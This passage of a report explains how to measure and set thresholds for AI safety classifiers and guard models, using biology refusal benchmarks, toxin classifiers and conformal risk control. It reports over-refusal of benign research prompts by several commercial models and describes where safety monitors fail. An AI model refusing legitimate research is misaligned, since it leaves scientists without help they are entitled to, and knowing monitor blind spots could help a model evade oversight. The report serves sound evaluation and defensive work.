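The choice of harmless prompts affects the score just as much. In RefusalBench, Anthropic's four models together refused 10.1% of benign prompts about predicting a protein's structure and 83.6% of benign prompts about designing an enzyme. They refused every dual-use prompt of both kinds, so J was about 0.90 for structure prediction and 0.16 for enzyme design. The single figure published for each model is an average over the benchmark's mix of tasks.

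Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) give an even clearer example in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*. They trained two small classifiers to block requests to design toxic proteins, using the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts for both. One classifier started from BERT-large, a general language model, and the other, BioSafe-Guard, from a model trained on biomedical papers.

The BERT classifier stopped 97.5% of 631 new toxin-design requests and only 0.7% of 300 harmless protein-design requests, for a J of 0.968. Quan and colleagues then placed it in front of Gemini 3 Flash and gave the combined system the biology questions from a standard exam-style benchmark. Gemini's score fell from 94.0% to 55.5%. The classifier can lower the score only by blocking questions, so it must have blocked at least 38.5% of them. If these questions replace the protein-design requests as the harmless class, J is at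 most 0.59.

BioSafe-Guard blocked 98.9% of the toxin requests and 1.0% of the harmless protein-design requests, and it lowered exam scores by only 0.8 points. The two classifiers performed almost identically on harmless prompts resembling their training data. Only the exam questions, a different kind of harmless prompt, showed that the other classifier would have been unusable for a biology student.

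Quan and colleagues found a similar effect in tools that classify amino-acid sequences instead of text. They ran four toxin classifiers on known toxins and 300 non-toxic proteins from the same public database. One tool accepts only sequences of up to 500 amino acids, so it was tested on fewer proteins.

| Toxin classifier | Sensitivity | Specificity | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxinPred2 | 93.2% (588/631) | 97.3% (292/300) | 0.905 |
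| ToxDL | 85.9% (542/631) | 98.3% (295/300) | 0.842 |
| TOXIFY | 79.4% (481/606) | 98.5% (199/202) | 0.779 |
| ToxinPred3 | 33.6% (212/631) | 99.0% (297/300) | 0.326 |

Nearly all the difference in J comes from sensitivity. ToxinPred3 was designed for peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. This may partly explain why it missed two thirds of a test set that includes proteins several hundred amino acids long.

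ToxinPred2's lead depends on what it has to distinguish toxins from. It considers only the proportions of amino acids, not their order. When Quan and colleagues generated random sequences with the same average proportions as the toxins, it classified 57.1% of them as toxic. Against random sequences, its J would be about 0.36. This matters a lot when screening the output of a language model, which often produces sequences with no biological meaning, though it may matter little for natural proteins. Quan and colleagues therefore added a separate check of whether a sequence resembles a real protein, and together the checks rejected every random sequence.

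Testers can also make the harmless set deliberately difficult. Many of the 144 prompts in BioTIER that systems should answer are on subjects closely related to dangerous ones, and *BioTIER* attributes most of the mistaken refusals by cautious models to those prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 23.7% of the set, but it would probably refuse a much smaller share of biology homework questions. Difficult prompts help testers find where a system starts refusing, but a developer needs a random sample of real traffic to predict how many ordinary users the system will block.

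### What the score describes

All of the model results above are for complete services, which may include one or more classifiers. In the should-refuse part of RefusalBench, every refusal from a Claude model was a filtering notice from Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs use its models, rather than text the model had written. Weidener and colleagues therefore interpret their results as measuring the "access path", everything between the user's request and the reply. A shared filter would also explain why three of the four Claude models refused almost the same share of benign prompts, between 32.3% and 33.3%.

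This makes the scores useful to a scientist choosing a service but less useful to a developer choosing a classifier. A classifier adds nothing by blocking a request the model already refuses, so the developer needs to know the classifier's sensitivity on requests the model would otherwise answer.

The instructions that accompany a prompt can change the score too. RefusalBench used a single neutral instruction, which described the model as a helpful research assistant in computational biology. Weidener and colleagues tried four alternatives on five models and 36 prompts, 12 of which were benign. Amazon Nova Pro refused no prompts under three of them and 86.7% of prompts under the fourth, which told the model to refuse if in doubt. It must have refused at least 60% of the benign prompts under that instruction, so its J was at most 0.40. Claude Opus 4.7's refusal rate hardly changed, staying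 between 94.4% and 100%.

Services also change over time. During the three months in which SecureBio finalized BioTIER, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30%, after Google added refusals at the API level. The model still answered as many harmless prompts as before, so J must have risen. Over the same period, GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 refused fewer dangerous prompts. Grok had the highest J in RefusalBench, while Gemini's was only 0.132, so the May ranking may already be out of date. In August, Anthropic also updated the biology safeguards of Fable 5, which RefusalBench didn't include.

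All five researchers work at Applied Scientific Intelligence, a scientific AI company, and they stress that a refusal at any step stops an automated research process. They therefore have a professional interest in fewer refusals. This doesn't invalidate their counts, most of which outsiders can check because the main prompts, grades and code are public. That interest may have influenced why they call the change in Opus 4.7 a regression, although a J of 0.234 supports that description if one accepts their labels.

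### Guard models tested on their own

Testing a guard model separately keeps its results from being confused with those of the model it protects. Quan and colleagues tested two general guards this way, and LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* covers six. LatchBio, which developed BioSecBench-Refusal, used 33 red-team and 40 routine tasks from that benchmark. J can be calculated wherever both error rates are available.

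| Test | Guard model | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quan and colleagues | Llama Guard 3 | 84.2% | 11.3% | 0.73 |
| Quan and colleagues | ShieldGemma | 24.7% | 9.3% | 0.15 |
| LatchBio | Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% | 0.21 |
| LatchBio | gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% | −0.03 |
| LatchBio | Nemotron | 9% | 12% | −0.03 |

The tests in this table used different kinds of prompts, so the scores do not show that Llama Guard became worse between versions 3 and 4. Quan and colleagues used plainly worded requests for toxins, whereas LatchBio used tasks with hidden risks and included long stretches of genetic data, which general guards were not designed to interpret. In LatchBio's test, the guard WildGuard sometimes responded to these data by repeating text endlessly instead of giving a verdict.

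LatchBio's explanation for the false alarms is plausible. Five of the six guards flagged a harmless genetic toolkit for *Salmonella*, a malaria-control project and a study of meningitis, all of which contain alarming words. Llama Guard 4 also tended to catch the harmful tasks for the wrong reason, classifying them as abuse of computer code and rarely as weapons.

LatchBio ran this small test itself and published it as a blog post. The company reports that Nemotron got about 28% of the tasks right, but the rates in the table imply about 52%. The results are a good reason to test general guards on biological data before relying on them, though there are too few results to rank the guards.

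Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* uses far more prompts, 7,232 from three public collections. Most of them concern general harms such as violence, harassment and crime, so a guard's place in this ranking is weak evidence of how it would handle virology. NVIDIA, which makes several of the guards tested, was a partner in producing the comparison, though Artificial Analysis describes its analysis as independent.

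The headline score is the average F1 across the three collections. F1 depends on the share of prompts that are harmful, which is about 7% in ToxicChat and 44% in XSTest. A guard with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate on both would therefore score about 0.70 on ToxicChat and 0.92 on XSTest. Artificial Analysis also shows sensitivity and specificity separately, and those are the better figures for choosing a guard.

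In medicine, blocking a question can itself cause harm. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) compiled 1,100 high-risk medical queries on subjects such as overdoses, covert poisoning and drug interactions, and used them to test 15 language models and four guards. They conclude that guards prevent some unsafe answers but block too crudely and often leave the user without safe advice.

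All 1,100 queries call for refusal, caution or redirection, so they can't provide the false positive rate that J requires. A guard that blocked everything would produce no unsafe answers. Li and colleagues therefore also score "safe helpfulness", or whether the user gets a safe alternative. For someone worried about a dangerous combination of medicines, a warning and advice to call a poison centre is much better than a refusal, but a table with only "flagged" and "let through" doesn't show the difference.

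### When people disagree about the labels

Suppose that a share a of the prompts in the harmful set are really harmless, and a share b of those in the harmless set are really harmful. If the system treats the mislabelled prompts like others of their true kind, the test gives

measured J = (1 − a − b) × true J

Wrong labels pull J towards zero. If a fifth of RefusalBench's dual-use prompts were in fact legitimate requests, a perfect system would score 0.80, almost exactly Grok's result. Grok's score could therefore mean that it misses many dangerous requests, or that it makes very few mistakes but was tested on prompts with disputed labels.

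The judges in RefusalBench agreed closely on whether an answer was a refusal, with an average score of 0.887 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. That agreement doesn't show whether the system should have refused.

Even identifying a refusal can be difficult. Quan and colleagues had two people label 200 answers as refusals or compliance, and the two agreed on 90.5%. After settling the disagreements, the researchers used the labels to test three automatic methods. One, a search for typical refusal phrases, found only 56.4% of the refusals but correctly classified 96.2% of the compliant answers. Another, GPT-4o, found 89.4% of the refusals and correctly classified 98.1% of the compliant answers.

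The effect on a benchmark follows from the formula that Collot and colleagues used for LLM judges. If the judge makes the same kinds of error on harmful and harmless prompts, then

measured J = judge's J × system's J

The phrase search has a J of 0.53, so with it as the judge, a system with a true J of 0.80 would appear to have a J of 0.42. With GPT-4o as the judge, whose J is 0.875, the same system would appear to have a J of 0.70. Two groups testing the same system on the same prompts could publish very different scores if they used different judges.

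RefusalBench uses phrase matching only for its should-refuse set. Weidener and colleagues' phrase matcher agreed with the panel of judges on 97.3% of 150 answers to the main prompts, so the distortion is probably small for most models. It could be larger for GPT-5.4 Mini, which refused 42.1% of dual-use prompts but apparently only 10.7% of openly harmful ones. More than a third of its dual-use refusals were indirect, and a search for standard phrases might miss such refusals.

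The paper also gives three definitions of a "strict" refusal. In the methods section, the term covers direct refusals and unusable replies. In the results section, it covers direct and indirect refusals, and in a supplement it covers all three. The published tables match the definition in the results section. Under the methods section's definition, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's refusal rate on dual-use prompts would be 9.0% instead of 17.0%. The rates on those prompts would stay the same for Grok and the Claude models, which rarely or never gave indirect refusals or unusable replies.

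None of these definitions counts partial compliance, which made up 64.3% of Gemini's answers to dual-use prompts. A partially compliant answer might leave out everything dangerous or give complete instructions with a warning. Telling which requires assessing the content of the answers, which Weidener and colleagues plan to do in a later version.

### How many prompts a test needs

Even with perfect labels, a small set of prompts gives only a rough estimate. If a test uses m harmful and n harmless prompts, the standard error of J is approximately

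SE = √[TPR·(1 − TPR)/m + FPR·(1 − FPR)/n]

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the measured value. LatchBio's test used 33 harmful and 40 harmless tasks, which gives Llama Guard 4, the best guard in the test, a standard error of 0.11. Its interval runs from about zero to 0.42, so it may be no better than chance on tasks of this kind.

Repeating prompts can make a sample look larger than it is. RefusalBench has 47 benign prompts, and five attempts at each produce about 235 answers per model. Weidener and colleagues calculate each model's interval from all of its answers, which gives 27.6% to 39.6% for Claude Opus 4.6's refusal rate on benign prompts. But repeating a prompt mainly shows how consistent the model is, and reveals little about how it would respond to a different prompt. If Claude Opus 4.6 responded the same way every time a prompt was repeated,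 the effective sample size would be 47, and its interval would widen to roughly 22% to 48%.

The difference affects the main ranking. With 235 independent answers per tier, the interval for J would be 0.73 to 0.84 for Grok 4.20 and 0.61 to 0.73 for Opus 4.6, which puts Grok clearly ahead. With 47, the intervals are 0.67 to 0.91 and 0.53 to 0.80, which overlap considerably. The correct width is somewhere between these, depending on how much each model's answers vary. The decline from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 is much more certain, because both models received the same prompts and all 21 changes on benign prompts went in the same direction.

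The should-refuse set is even smaller, with only 15 different prompts. Seven models each refused all 75 attempts, and Weidener and colleagues give a confidence interval of 95.1% to 100% for their refusal rates. Counting only the 15 different prompts lowers the bottom of that interval to about 80%. Weidener and colleagues set a target refusal rate of at least 95% for a well-aligned model. Showing that a model meets this target with the same level of confidence would take about 73 different prompts, all refused.

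BioTIER's 398 dangerous prompts allow more precise estimates, to within about 3 percentage points for a system with 90% sensitivity. Comparisons between its categories are less precise. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam refused 62.9% of the 249 catastrophe-related prompts and 67.3% of the 149 on dual-use research. The gap of 4.4 points is smaller than its standard error of 4.9, so it isn't good evidence for the worrying possibility that Beam is less likely to refuse prompts about catastrophes.

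Low false positive rates require the largest samples to measure. If a classifier flags none of n harmless prompts, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That upper limit is about 6% for RefusalBench's 47 harmless prompts, 2% for BioTIER's 144, and 1% for the 300 that Quan and colleagues used. Anthropic's system flagged 0.05% of live queries. Showing that a classifier's false positive rate is no higher than that would take about 6,000 harmless prompts with none flagged.

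## How an operating threshold is chosen and justified

The best threshold for a classifier depends on how common harmful requests are and how bad each kind of error is. Decision theory combines these into one quantity, the expected loss. Most developers use simpler rules, such as a cap on false positives, but every threshold implies some view of how bad a missed harmful request is compared with a false positive.

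### Expected loss and two tests of usefulness

Let P be the base rate, M the cost of a miss and B the cost of a false block. The expected loss per request is

loss = P·M·(1 − TPR) + (1 − P)·B·FPR

The first term is the loss from harmful requests that get through, and the second is the loss from harmless requests that the classifier blocks. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (De Paula, Mouriño and Domingues, 2026) uses the same formula to choose cutoffs for blood tests.

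M and B are averages. Most people who get a harmful answer will never hurt anyone with it, so M has to include the chance that harm follows. B depends on what the developer does after a flag. A developer that pauses some answers and bans some accounts has two values of B, and should use a much higher threshold for bans than for pauses.

A useful classifier has to do better than two policies that need no classifier at all. Blocking nothing costs P·M per request, and blocking everything costs (1 − P)·B. Comparing these with the expected loss gives two conditions on the cost ratio M/B:

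better than blocking nothing: M/B > (1 − P)/P × FPR/TPR

better than blocking everything: M/B < (1 − P)/P × (1 − FPR)/(1 − TPR)

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and the classifier catches 90% of harmful requests. At a false positive rate of 1%, it blocks about 111 harmless requests for each harmful one it catches (9,999 × 0.01/0.90), so it is better than no classifier only if a miss does more than about 111 times as much harm as a false block. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, it blocks only about 5.6 harmless requests per catch, and a miss has to do only about 5.6 times as much harm.

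The classifier with the 1% rate also beats blocking everything unless a miss is more than about 99,000 times as bad as a false block. No company would close a general chatbot on those grounds, but the limit falls as harmful requests become more common. If one request in 100 on a narrow subject were harmful, the limit would be about 980, so a company that considered a miss 1,000 times as bad as a false block should refuse the whole subject.

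Base rates are hard to measure, and published ones can be misleading. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a guard model for Taiwanese users trained on a pool of 18,134 prompts. It reports that 7.18% of the pool is unsafe and that this share reflects real conversations with AI systems. At that base rate, the classifier with a 1% false positive rate would be worth having even if a miss were only 0.14 times as bad as a false block.

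But the 7.18% comes largely from how the pool was built. Of its 1,302 unsafe prompts, 633 came from a language model with its safety training removed, and 621 came from an online forum. The other 48 came from a set of 21,012 distinct prompts in conversations with a chatbot, a rate of about 0.23%, or somewhat more if the automatic screening missed some. At that rate, the required cost ratio is 4.9. The unsafe categories are broad, so requests for help with weapons must be even rarer.

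### The best threshold

A threshold can pass both tests without being the best one. Suppose a developer lowers it slightly, so that TPR rises by a small amount ΔTPR and FPR by ΔFPR. The change reduces the expected loss if P·M·ΔTPR is greater than (1 − P)·B·ΔFPR, which means

ΔTPR/ΔFPR > k, where k = (1 − P)·B / (P·M)

For very small changes, the left side is the slope of the ROC curve, which equals the likelihood ratio at that score, or how many times more common the score is among harmful requests than among harmless ones. The developer should keep lowering the threshold until this ratio falls to k, the weight on false positives in the score TPR − k·FPR that Baranovski uses.

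Youden's J is TPR − FPR, so it peaks where a small change in the threshold adds equally to both rates, at a likelihood ratio of 1. Maximising J therefore minimises expected loss only when k is 1, which means that the loss from a miss is (1 − P)/P times the loss from a false block. Smits warned against adopting this implicit ratio by default.

In an invented example, the scores for harmless requests follow a bell curve, and those for harmful requests follow one of the same width, centred three standard deviations higher. One request in 10,000 is harmful, and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false block, so k is about 100.

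| | Threshold that maximises J | Threshold that minimises loss | No classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations above the harmless average | 1.50 | 3.04 | – |
| Sensitivity | 93.3% | 48.6% | 0% |
| False positive rate | 6.7% | 0.12% | 0% |
| J | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Loss per million requests, in false blocks | 67,500 | 6,300 | 10,000 |

The threshold with the highest J results in nearly seven times as much loss as having no classifier. The best threshold misses half of the harmful requests because catching more of them would add more loss from false blocks than it would prevent.

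De Paula and colleagues prove that there is a single best threshold if the likelihood ratio always rises with the score and passes through k. If it doesn't always rise, the ROC curve may have the right slope at several thresholds, and the developer has to compare their losses directly. In their analysis of SARS-CoV-2 antibody data, the cost-based cutoff reduced the estimated loss by up to 63% compared with the cutoff that maximises J. They warn that P must be the base rate in the population where the test will be used, not the proportion in the study. If the base rate is 1 in 10,000, a developer who instead used the proportion from a balanced test set would change (1 − P)/P from 9,999 to 1.

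The rule is simpler when the score is a calibrated probability, meaning that about 30% of requests scored 0.3 are harmful. The developer should then flag a request if its score is at least B/(B + M), where B is the harm done by a false block and M is the harm done by a miss. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses this threshold for computer-security alerts. If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false block, the developer should flag any request with at least about a 1% chance of being harmful.

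Developers rarely train guard models on realistic proportions of harmful and harmless prompts. If they use equal numbers of each, a well-calibrated score of 0.5 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1, so the usual default threshold of 0.5 maximises Youden's J. At a base rate of one harmful request in 10,000, a request with that score has only a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful.

### Decision curves

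Few companies could state their cost ratio with any confidence. Decision curve analysis, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed for medicine in 2006, compares classifiers over a range of ratios. It uses a quantity called net benefit:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × B/M) / number of requests

This is the loss the classifier prevents compared with blocking nothing, measured in misses avoided per request. Doctors usually express the ratio as a threshold probability. A doctor who orders a biopsy when the chance of cancer reaches 10% treats one cancer found early as worth nine unnecessary biopsies.

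The table gives the net benefit per million requests for the two classifiers with 90% sensitivity, again with 100 harmful requests per million.

| Cost of a miss, in false blocks | FPR 1% | FPR 0.05% | Block everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −910 | 40 | −99,890 |
| 100 | −10 | 85 | −9,899 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 89.5 | −900 |
| 10,000 | 89 | 90 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 90 | 90 | 99 |

Two managers who disagree about whether a miss is 10 or 10,000 times as bad as a false block can still agree on the classifier with the lower false positive rate, because it has the highest net benefit across that range. If two classifiers' net benefit curves cross within the plausible range, the managers have to settle how much worse a miss is. They also need a realistic base rate, because a decision curve from a balanced test set would make almost any classifier look useful.

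### Maximising J

Researchers comparing classifiers on a benchmark often choose the threshold with the highest J. They can apply this rule to every classifier in the same way, without weighing the harm of each kind of error or knowing the base rate. *Steer-to-Detect* (Liang and Li, 2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, offers it as an alternative way to set the threshold. The paper reports that the rule can keep false positives competitively low in practice, although nothing in the method ensures this. Low false positives are most likely when the two groups' scores barely overlap, because almost any threshold between them then produces few errors.

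Maximising J is also defensible for a cheap first check that only triggers a better one, as in Smits's example of medical screening. It fails when harm is rare and a flag leads straight to a block. De Paula and colleagues describe an equivalent case in medicine, where the J-maximising cutoff in a survey for a rare infection produces more false positives than laboratories can retest.

### A cap on false positives

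For their main method, Liang and Li cap the false positive rate because falsely accusing a student of using AI can do serious harm. They score a separate sample of human-written texts and choose the lowest threshold that flags no more than a set share of them. A developer can set a safety classifier's threshold the same way, using harmless requests.

A product team would defend capping the false positive rate because the cap directly limits how many ordinary users the classifier blocks. The team also needs no harmful examples or base rate to apply it, but still has to justify the level of the cap. *Gate AI* (2026), a benchmark report on a security tool for language models, chooses the threshold settings with the best F1 among those with a false positive rate of at most 1%. It justifies this limit by citing operators, who say that users start to ignore or bypass the detector above roughly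 that rate.

Liang and Li prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the true false positive rate differs from the target by no more than

√[ln(2/δ) / (2n)] + 1/n

where n is the number of harmless items in the sample. With 10,000 items and 95% confidence, this is 1.4 percentage points, which is little comfort to someone aiming for 1%. But the formula has to cover every possible target. For a 1% target, the usual sampling error is much smaller, and the true rate would normally be between about 0.8% and 1.2%.

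The cap does not determine how many harmful requests the classifier catches. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) varied the cap for seven classifiers and counted how many of 344 harmful requests got past each one. The protected model had refused each of these requests in one wording and answered it in another. The results for WildGuard, an open guard model, can be used to estimate the likelihood ratio between successive thresholds.

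| FPR on ordinary prompts | Requests let through, of 344 | Sensitivity | J | Gain in TPR ÷ rise in FPR since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 298 | 13.4% | 0.13 | 134 |
| 0.5% | 221 | 35.8% | 0.35 | 56 |
| 1% | 177 | 48.5% | 0.48 | 26 |
| 2% | 133 | 61.3% | 0.59 | 13 |
| 5% | 80 | 76.7% | 0.72 | 5.1 |
| 10% | 39 | 88.7% | 0.79 | 2.4 |

The last column shows how many points of sensitivity each increase in the cap gains per added point of false positives. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and a miss is as bad as 1,000 false blocks, k is about 10. A developer should then raise the cap from 1% to 2%, where the gain is 13, but not from 2% to 5%, where it is only 5.1. J is still rising at 10%, so a developer who maximised it would block at least one ordinary prompt in ten.

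The same calculation can start from a cap and find the values of k that would justify it. Of the caps in the table, 1% is the best choice only if k is between 13 and 26. At a base rate of one in 10,000, that means a miss is about 390 to 780 times as bad as a false block. A developer who can't explain why a miss is that much worse hasn't justified the cap. Karne's requests concern general harms such as fraud, violence and harassment, so the figures for weapons requests could be quite different.

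A strict cap can make a classifier useless. With a 0.1% cap, Qwen3Guard, another open guard model, missed all 344 requests, and with a 1% cap it missed 245.

### A minimum sensitivity

Someone responsible for preventing biological attacks might instead set a minimum sensitivity first, such as 95%, and accept whatever false positive rate results. This makes sense if missing a harmful request could contribute to a catastrophe and a flag causes little harm. On Karne's requests, however, WildGuard would need a false positive rate above 10% to reach even 90% sensitivity.

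*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), an audit of probes and guard models, also found that high sensitivity led to many false positives. At 95% sensitivity, a classifier for detecting compliant answers wrongly flagged 27.7% of negatives on the subjects it was calibrated for, and 34.7% on average on other subjects.

Whether a threshold meets the sensitivity floor also depends on which harmful examples are used to test it. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) placed Jev, a commercial decision model that returns the probability that a prompt is harmful, in front of a small language model. With a threshold of 0.5, the combined system answered 2 of 520 harmful prompts from the public AdvBench collection and 15 of the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest. A developer who required 99% sensitivity would have met the target on AdvBench but missed it on XSTest, where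 sensitivity was 92.5%.

### Conformal risk control

A classifier that misses 5% of the harmful requests in a sample may miss a larger share of new ones. Conformal risk control sets a threshold that limits the expected miss rate on new requests, without assuming a particular shape for the score distribution. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to classifiers that monitor an answer or conversation as it unfolds.

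To bound the miss rate, the developer collects n harmful requests that played no part in training and scores them. For each possible threshold, the developer counts the number of misses, m, and then picks the highest threshold for which

(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the largest acceptable miss rate. With 200 harmful requests and a limit of 5%, m can be at most 9, because 10/201 is just under 5% and 11/201 is above it. The developer therefore puts the threshold just below the tenth-lowest score.

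The proof assumes that a new harmful request, added to the 200, is equally likely to have any rank among the 201 scores. The classifier misses it only if its score is among the ten lowest, which has a probability of at most 10/201. The added 1 in the formula accounts for the new request. It also means that with fewer than 19 harmful requests, the only way to guarantee a miss rate of at most 5% is to flag everything.

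Every rank is equally likely if the old and new requests are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint probability distribution. Requests drawn at random from one unchanging source are exchangeable, but requests from a red-teaming exercise in March and from real misusers in September probably aren't, especially if the misusers have learned which requests get blocked. The bound could then fail badly without any sign of it in the calibration data.

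Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all possible calibration samples, and an unlucky sample can give a threshold with a miss rate above ε. Schirmer and colleagues therefore describe a stricter version that keeps the true miss rate below ε with a chosen probability. With 200 requests, a limit of 5% and 95% confidence, an exact binomial calculation allows 4 misses instead of 9. The threshold has to be lower, so more harmless requests will be blocked.

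A safety team could defend conformal control to a regulator because it provides a mathematical justification for the threshold, with explicit assumptions. It also needs little labelled data. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) found that 200 labelled attacks were nearly as good as 800 for calibrating a language model that sorts security alerts.

Schirmer and colleagues mostly use conformal control to limit false alarms. They treat each conversation as one item and count any alarm during a safe conversation as an error, so the threshold accounts for the many chances a long conversation has to trigger a false alarm. False alarms stayed within their targets on two collections of harmful conversations and prompts. Sensitivity still depended on the classifier, because conformal control sets the threshold without improving the classifier itself. It was close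 to 100% for a classifier trained on similar data but below 80% for Llama Guard on red-teaming conversations.

*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) compared several ways of choosing thresholds under an error budget. Thresholds chosen simply because they met the budget on a calibration sample exceeded it on new data in 51.7% of settings, by an average of 1.17 percentage points. A rate near half is expected, because a threshold that uses the whole budget on one sample is about as likely to be over it as under it on the next. A method with a high-probability guarantee of staying within the budget avoided most of this risk, but it found an acceptable policy in only 21.3% of cases when the budget was 5%.

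A bound on the overall miss rate can also hide a dangerously high miss rate in one domain. If biology requests are rare, a classifier could miss a large share of them and almost none in cybersecurity, and still have a 5% miss rate across biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which applies conformal control to the actions of AI agents, reduces this problem by giving each type of information in an action its own threshold and error budget. Types with too few examples have to share a threshold.

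### Fitting flags to reviewers

If people read every flagged exchange, their time limits the number of flags. A team that can read 2,000 of a million daily exchanges might set the threshold so that the classifier flags the highest-scoring 0.2%. A manager would justify this by arguing that any further flags would go unread and so wouldn't protect anyone.

A small error in the false positive rate can add many false alarms. *ConformalGuard* (2026) gives the example of a phishing filter that sends 500 legitimate emails a day to analysts at a false positive rate of 1%. If the true rate is 1.5%, analysts get 750. In the paper's tests of several language models as filters with a 1% target, the usual calibration methods missed the target by about 1.2 percentage points on average, while conformal calibration stayed within it on emails like those used for calibration.

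This rule is weak because it bases the threshold on staffing, which has nothing to do with danger. If a coordinated group sent thousands of harmful requests in a day, a system that always flagged the top 2,000 requests would raise its threshold just as the threat increased. Any company using the rule should at least calculate how many harmful requests fall below the cutoff and decide whether it needs more reviewers.

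### When the traffic changes

All of these rules rely on data that resemble the traffic the classifier will see. Thresholds are often poor at keeping their intended false positive rate on a different set of harmless prompts, an ability that *Beyond AUROC* (2026) calls "calibration transfer".

Karne set seven classifiers to flag 1% of 10,000 prompts from WildChat. At the same thresholds, the classifiers flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of chatbot conversations. When Karne recalibrated them to flag 1% of the LMSYS prompts, they flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of the WildChat prompts, and WildGuard missed 258 of the 344 harmful requests, up from 177. Both sets contain real people's prompts, with apparently toxic ones removed. But 46% of the WildChat prompts are in English, compared with 79% of the LMSYS prompts, and 28% of the LMSYS prompts contain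 markers in place of removed personal information.

Even a difficult benchmark of harmless prompts can underestimate how often a classifier will flag real traffic. XSTest's 250 safe questions deliberately contain alarming words, but WildGuard flagged none of them at the threshold where it flagged at least 2% of LMSYS prompts.

A threshold set on one subject can produce far more false positives on another. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* set a probe's threshold on each of 20 subjects, aiming for a 5% false positive rate, and tested it on the other 19. The median false positive rate on a new subject was 7%, but in the worst twentieth of cases it was at least 26%. The probe still ranked answers well, with an AUROC of at least 0.79 for every pair of subjects. A high AUROC on biology therefore wouldn't show that a threshold chosen on general chat was suitable for biology.

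Conformal thresholds can fail in a different way when the data change. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* moved them between two collections of network traffic. The error rate stayed within its limit in all eight tests, but in one of them the threshold was almost useless because the system passed 95.7% of cases to a human.

Traffic also changes over time. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) studies tests for detecting groups of accounts that are trying to copy a model. Thresholds set on early weeks for a 1% false alarm rate gave alarms in 12% of later harmless weeks. Calibrating on shuffled individual accounts didn't help, because shuffling destroys the trends and clusters in real traffic. Resampling whole past weeks worked better, but most tests still gave too many alarms. These tests assess a week's traffic rather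 than a single request, but developers of request classifiers can also calibrate on whole recent periods and check the flag rate regularly.

A new classifier needs a new threshold. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compared six small models that decide when an AI assistant should offer a hint. The threshold that gave a 2% false alarm rate varied more than threefold across the models, and one model's F1 fell by 28 points when it used another model's threshold. A safety team that replaces its guard model and keeps the old threshold runs the same risk, although the paper did not study a safety task.

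### Tuning and testing on the same prompts

When a developer tries many thresholds on a set of prompts and reports the best result, that result is partly due to luck. Some harmless prompts in the set happen to get low scores and some harmful ones high scores, and the chosen threshold is fitted to these accidents, which won't recur in new prompts. The more thresholds the developer tries, the more luck inflates the reported result.

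Cognetti and Krishnamachari's study of Jev shows this more clearly than most, because it reports results both with and without separate test data. They used 970 prompts, 250 of them harmless. Besides the single threshold, they tried a tiered system that blocked high-scoring prompts, let low-scoring ones through, and had Jev check the answers to the rest. The first version they tried refused 4.0% of harmless prompts and answered 5.6% of harmful ones.

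The tiered system's apparent advantage over a single threshold of 0.5 came from comparing the two at different false positive rates. The single threshold refused 10.8% of harmless prompts and answered 2.4% of harmful ones. Raising it to 0.765 lowered refusals to 4.0%, matching the tiered system, while only 4.6% of harmful prompts were answered. When the researchers tuned all three of the tiered system's thresholds, it regained a small lead at the same refusal rate, answering 3.9% of harmful prompts.

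They acknowledge that they chose and scored those settings on the same 970 prompts. They then tuned both systems on 60% of the prompts, allowing each to refuse at most 10% of the harmless ones, and tested both on the rest. In that test, each system refused 14.0% of harmless prompts and answered 2.8% of harmful ones. After tuning, the tiered system no longer sent any answers for checking, so it lost its advantage.

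Most of the rise from 10% to 14% could be chance. The researchers tuned on about 150 harmless prompts and tested on about 100, and with samples that small, a gap of four percentage points is only about one standard error. Tuning one threshold to a 10% cap on 150 prompts should, on average, give a true rate of about 10.6%. Sampling error this large is also a good reason not to trust a threshold chosen on a few hundred prompts, whether the true rate is above or below the measured one.

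Separate test prompts give a fairer result only if they differ from the tuning prompts as much as real traffic will. Cognetti and Krishnamachari split a single collection, so their test could reveal overfitting to individual prompts but not the effect of a change in the kind of prompt. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) used a stricter test on a classifier meant to detect harmful instructions passing between AI agents. Xiao calibrated the classifier on 192 legitimate replies from each of two language models, then tested it on replies to requests built from entirely different templates.

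The calibrated thresholds produced no false alarms on the calibration replies, but on new templates they produced 15 in 192 replies for one model and 69 in 192 for the other. The classifier caught 11 of 19 harmful messages at its default threshold and only 1 at the calibrated thresholds. The calibration replies came from only 24 templates, with eight replies each. If Xiao had mixed the templates and split the replies at random, the same templates would have appeared in both the calibration and test sets, and the threshold might well have looked safe.

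## Classifiers in sequence within one deployed system

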